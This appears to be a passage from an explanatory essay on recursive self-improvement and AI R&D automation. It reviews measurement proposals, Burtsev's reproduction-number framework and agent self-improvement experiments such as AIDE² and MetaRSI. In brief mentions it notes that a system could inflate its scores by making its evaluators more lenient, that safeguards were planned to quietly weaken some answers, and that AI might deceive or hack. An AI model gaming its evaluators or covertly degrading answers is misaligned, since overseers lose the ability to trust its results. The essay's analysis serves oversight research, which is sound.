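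Researchers need to measure the lead of internal models over public ones in both time and capability. If a company always releases its models after six months and progress becomes three times as fast, the delay stays the same, but the capability lead grows to 18 months of progress at the old pace. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected public release and six gave more mixed answers. Keeping a model internal could protect a company's advantage and save chips, but companies also need revenue. Safety work may also lengthen the delay, as when OpenAI spent six months on it before releasing GPT-4.

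Chan and colleagues propose two further measures: lists of the actions that AI systems may take without approval, and surveys of how AI contributes to major decisions. These could show whether people stay involved because AI lacks a skill or because the company has chosen to keep them. If people approve every large training run but almost never change the AI system's recommendation, the company requires their approval mainly as a matter of policy.

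### When the measures would move too late

Most of these measures describe automation that has already happened, and they may change very little just before research accelerates sharply. By Amdahl's law, if the share of work that runs 100 times faster rises by only four percentage points, from 95% to 99%, the overall speed triples.

AI companies would collect most of the data and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could check the figures or run staff surveys themselves. Some data, such as how a company divides its chips, would be valuable to competitors, so governments could collect them confidentially and publish industry totals.

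Reports would have to become more frequent as research sped up. In the 17-month example of accelerating progress, the last four doublings in software quality together take about three months. A government that received quarterly figures could learn of them only after AI software had become 16 times better.

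## Is recursive self-improvement the right central concept?

People need to agree on what they are trying to detect before they choose measurements. In 2026 many call it recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they use the phrase for several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### From a self-rewriting program to a company

Good had already described machines that design better machines, but the phrase "recursive self-improvement" entered the present debate largely through the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 1 December 2008, describes a hypothetical program that understands and rewrites its own code, so that each version is better at rewriting than the last. He expected such a process either to flatline or to "FOOM", slang for a sudden runaway rise, and thought it extremely unlikely to progress at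 anything like a human pace.

Self-improvement can stop after one step, as it does with a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. If programmers run an optimising compiler on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. But it produces the same translations as before, so running it on itself again changes nothing. For improvement to continue, the process has to improve the part of the system that finds improvements. LessWrong's wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this in its definition, which requires the system to improve its own ability to make self-improvements. The entry adds that each step will then bring exponentially more improvement than the last, but this doesn't follow from the definition, because a better improver may also face harder problems.

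The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published as a book in 2013 (Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world, arguing that useful improvements come from many places and spread. The same disagreement has returned in the debate about AI companies.

By 2026, companies were using the term for more than programs that rewrite themselves. Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can fully build their own successors. Such a system could write the code, choose the data and run the training for a separate model, then be retired without ever editing itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the term spread after Anthropic's June report and collects reactions to it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot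 of very sincere beliefs".

Researchers use the term just as broadly. A workshop on "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement" at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, included a talk on PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models (*Oral Session II*, 2026). *AREX* (2026) applies the term to a research assistant that rates its confidence in an answer and refines the answer or starts again if the rating is too low. This loop improves the answer but doesn't change the assistant. Others use the term more strictly. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI-written code is not yet genuine RSI, because people still decide which part of the code to improve and have to check the results.

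The choice of definition can affect what a company's customers get. Anthropic referred to recursive self-improvement when justifying safeguards for Claude Fable 5 that would have quietly weakened some of its answers about AI development. The software developer Willison criticised the safeguards, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company backed down after widespread criticism.

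METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which looks like neither of Yudkowsky's two outcomes. Perhaps the process is not yet improving itself in Yudkowsky's sense, since people still choose the research directions. Or perhaps the feedback is real but works more gradually than Yudkowsky expected.

### Four meanings

Most uses of the phrase refer to one of four things:

- Self-improvement: a system changes itself and does its work better.
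- Improver gain: a system becomes better at making improvements.
- Full automation: AI research no longer needs people.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs.

The compiler improves itself, but it becomes no better at finding improvements, people still write it, and nothing accelerates.

A system can also get better at improving itself without other gains. For example, a coding agent might find a more reliable way to test changes to its own code. Its next changes would be more likely to help, even though its work for users would not immediately improve and people would still choose its tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar criterion for RSI: whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

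The closest published example of full automation covers only one stage of AI research, post-training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the entire post-training of a mid-sized language model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. The system also detected that its internal score had stopped predicting the external one, and changed its search in response. But people had set the goal and the range of options, and the leaderboard result shows how good the trained model was, not whether the system had become better at training models. A company could automate all its research in this way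 and still find that each new model took longer to improve than the last.

Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation or a system that edits itself. Progress would accelerate even at a company where people chose every research direction and approved every model, provided that each new model made the staff productive enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research.

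### The case for the concept

A better AI model can help with most of the work of building its successor, whereas a better microscope helps biologists but does little to help engineers design the next microscope. Cunningham and colleagues separate this feedback loop from an older one, in which existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. People who study only how many tasks AI has taken over could miss the newer loop. In a July note, METR researchers say they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast capabilities and need to know whether to expect an acceleration.

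The loop can also be described precisely enough to measure, at least in principle. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a, the strength of the feedback, is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that gets through review, training and deployment to the successor, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and its effect fades if R_AI is below 1.

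Suppose a is 3, σ is 2, and half of each potential gain reaches the successor. R_AI is then 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using its agents' work, so that 80% of each potential gain reaches the successor, R_AI rises to 1.2. The models are equally capable in both cases, so a company could cross the threshold just by reorganising its research.

The length of the cycle limits how fast gains can grow, because a gain can multiply by at most R_AI in each cycle, however quickly research goes. If R_AI is 1.2, a gain can grow at most 1.44-fold in a year with a six-month cycle, or about 2.07-fold with a three-month cycle.

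Burtsev's framework also separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. More chips or staff can speed up research without changing R_AI. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI never reaches 1, but AI assistance still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 21. A company that has just crossed the threshold may look the same as one that is only making fast progress.

Nobody has directly measured the three quantities for a real company, and Burtsev chose the values in these scenarios to illustrate different outcomes. The framework replaces a vague phrase with quantities that researchers can try to measure, but it does not yet show which side of the threshold the industry is on.

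### Whose self?

Salvaggio, writing in November 2026, objects that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is a company made up of people, models and chips. Claude does not raise Anthropic's money, buy its chips or decide when to train the next Claude. Describing the whole operation as a machine improving itself can obscure who makes these decisions and who could make them differently.

Burtsev accepts much of this and treats RSI as a property of the whole research system, including its people. That answers the objection, but the "self" then depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the boundary surrounds one company, new chips are an outside input, and an acceleration that depends on them is not self-sustaining. If it surrounds the whole industry, including chip makers, the same acceleration may count as self-sustaining. Claims about RSI in this broad sense therefore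 mean little unless the analyst specifies the boundary.

Eric Drexler, who writes AI Prospects, sees improvement as spread across many AI tools. One tool might filter training data, another speed up chip code, and a third test models. Each makes the others' work easier, though none improves itself. On this view, someone watching for a single self-improving system could miss rapid improvement in the technology as a whole.

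The loop can also run between companies. Suppose a gain of one unit at a company leads to 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The rival's gains work the same way. At either company alone, a gain of one unit would shrink to 0.7 and then 0.49. But if both start with a gain of one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after, so the industry has crossed the threshold even though neither company would have done so alone.

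Burtsev compares two such arrangements. In the first, three fairly closed laboratories take 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to a far more capable system. In the second, three closely linked groups take 2.8 years, even though each puts in 20% less effort and none could sustain the loop alone. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism matters for oversight because an auditor who examined each company separately could conclude that none was near self-sustaining acceleration and be wrong about the industry. For the same reason, evidence from one company, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, cannot settle the question for the industry.

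Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the next leap in intelligence will come from large societies of people and AI agents, rather than from a single mind improving itself. In their view, intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They find something similar inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which produce internal debates between different points of view. Encouraging these debates made the models more accurate on hard problems. Evans and colleagues therefore want people to put as much effort into institutions for agents, including AI systems that audit one another, as into the agents themselves. They worry that policies aimed at a lone superintelligence would try to prevent something that may never exist.

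This is a good argument against the image of a lone mind, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion. The millions of automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine would also form a society. If well-organised groups of agents do better research than identical copies, better organisation would make the feedback stronger. Thinking of the researchers as a society helps explain how they could be productive, but it doesn't show that progress would be gradual or that people would keep an important role.

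### The case for "AI R&D automation"

CSET's workshop report uses "AI R&D automation" as its main term, which suits a report covering four trajectories, only one of them an explosion. "Recursive self-improvement" suggests a single system improving itself, with gains that build on one another. "AI R&D automation" assumes neither, so people who disagree about the future can still discuss what is happening now. Automation is also easier to observe, because a company can count the tasks it has handed over without knowing how automating them will affect the next model.

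Defenders of RSI can reply that this neutrality leaves out the most important question, which is whether progress will keep speeding up. A record of automation therefore needs a separate account of the feedback, though that account does not have to use the word "self".

### Do better agents make better improvers?

Researchers test the narrower idea of an improver gain by letting an AI agent rewrite an agent's code, keeping the versions that work, and checking whether later versions are better at producing further improvements.

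The best-known experiment is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for today's systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead. It started with a simple coding agent built around a language model. The agent studied its own failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. Every version that still worked went into an archive, and the program chose the next agents to modify from that archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model and the rules for choosing which agents to modify stayed the same throughout.

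Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. They offer some support for this, since the results were worse when the original agent made all the modifications than when the modified agents made them. This suggests that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the improver and the code it works on change together in such a run, so the result does not show how well an early and a late agent would improve the same code.

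*Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that an agent's test score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. For example, one agent might score 45% but have descendants that never exceed 46%, while another scores 40% but has descendants that reach 55%. A search that always favours the higher score would choose the wrong parent. The paper instead proposes judging an agent by the combined scores of its descendants.

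A more direct test is to give an older and a newer improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the successors they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test.

The company Weco came close to running one. It announced its system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026 (Noqta, *AIDE²*, 2026), and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. A research agent that Weco's staff had built over two years proposed changes to the code of a simpler agent. Each new version of the simpler agent then tackled a set of AI research and engineering tasks on a fixed budget, and the system kept a version only if it beat the previous best on hidden data.

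In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the agent Weco's staff had built. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests. The computing budget and the underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better search and memory. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the process worked more than once, though the results varied.

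Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each round edits the most recently accepted version. By a stricter standard, it was not even self-improvement. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) does not count an earlier system as self-improving because one agent did the task and a separate agent improved it. AIDE² also separated these roles, since the agent making the changes was not itself changed during the eight days.

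Weco then ran what it calls an "ignition test", which compared an improved agent with the human-built one at improving agents. The version accepted at step 47 and the human-built agent each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to support a conclusion and more runs too expensive.

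AIDE² therefore showed that an AI system can produce a better research agent, but not that the new agent is better at improving other agents. The test was demanding because it compared the new agent with the one that created it. The new agent may still be much better at improving other agents than the simple agent it descended from.

The most favourable result comes from another system, MetaRSI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) reports that when an original and an updated improver worked on the same system with equal budgets, the updated one added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. Over five rounds, the updated improver added 26.2 points in total and the original 20.7. This is evidence that the improver itself got better, though the budgets exclude the resources used to update it. However, the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers, so improvement did not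 accelerate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves "recursive improvement" for improver gains that continue over successive generations, which is harder to show than a single successful update.

### What the wider record contains

Few experiments have compared improvers under equal conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claim to have produced a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and a matched budget. The later improver did better in three of these, including MetaRSI, and the fourth had mixed results. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs, so many of the reported successes could be partly luck.

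An AI assistant did much of this audit's initial classification, and human reviewers often overruled it in the sample they checked. The percentages for all 90 studies are therefore approximate. The count of improver comparisons is more reliable, because a second coder assessed those studies independently.

Chen, Wang and Qu cover a larger and more loosely defined field. They sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them posted in 2026, and found that nearly all study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard and people check the results. Hardly any describe open-ended RSI, which they define as a system also changing the standard by which it judges improvement. Self-improvement worked best where a proof checker or a program could verify the answers, and worst where a model had to judge itself.

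The fixed standard can itself limit progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (Liu et al., University of Cambridge and collaborators, 2026) explains that an agent's progress slows or stalls once it has learned everything a test can distinguish. To avoid this, the paper proposes changing the evaluators along with the agents, and using known correct answers to determine when a new evaluator may replace an old one. Without some such check, a system could raise its scores simply by making its evaluators more lenient.

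Chen, Wang and Qu suggest that mature self-improving systems may improve mainly by accumulating tested methods, while the underlying ability of their models rises much more slowly. That fits the published experiments, most of which improve the software around a model. But the AI companies that can afford to train new models publish only part of their work, so the literature is better evidence of what small research teams have tried than of what the leading companies can do.

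### Choosing a concept for the question

Each concept suits a different question, and people who rely on only one of them can overlook something important.

| Concept | Question it suits | What people may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Improver gain | Does a new system produce better successors than the old one did? | The people, chips and tools around the system |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Will progress keep speeding up? | Who makes the decisions, and dangers that need no acceleration |
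| AI R&D automation | Which work have people handed over? | Whether handing it over speeds up progress |
| Societies of agents and people | How do they divide the work and check one another? | How fast capabilities are rising |

The difference matters most when a rule uses the term. If a government banned "recursive self-improvement" as *AREX* uses the term, the ban would cover an assistant that checks its own answers. If the ban covered only programs that rewrite themselves, a company could still let AI systems do nearly all the work of building a separate successor.

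The word "self" also draws attention to what an AI system might want. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), Salib argues that AI systems may have reasons to avoid self-improvement. Even if that is right, a company can train a more capable successor regardless of what its current model would prefer. Salib also warns that AI could cause a catastrophe without improving itself, for example by hacking, deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. A safety policy that applies only once self-improvement begins would not address those dangers.
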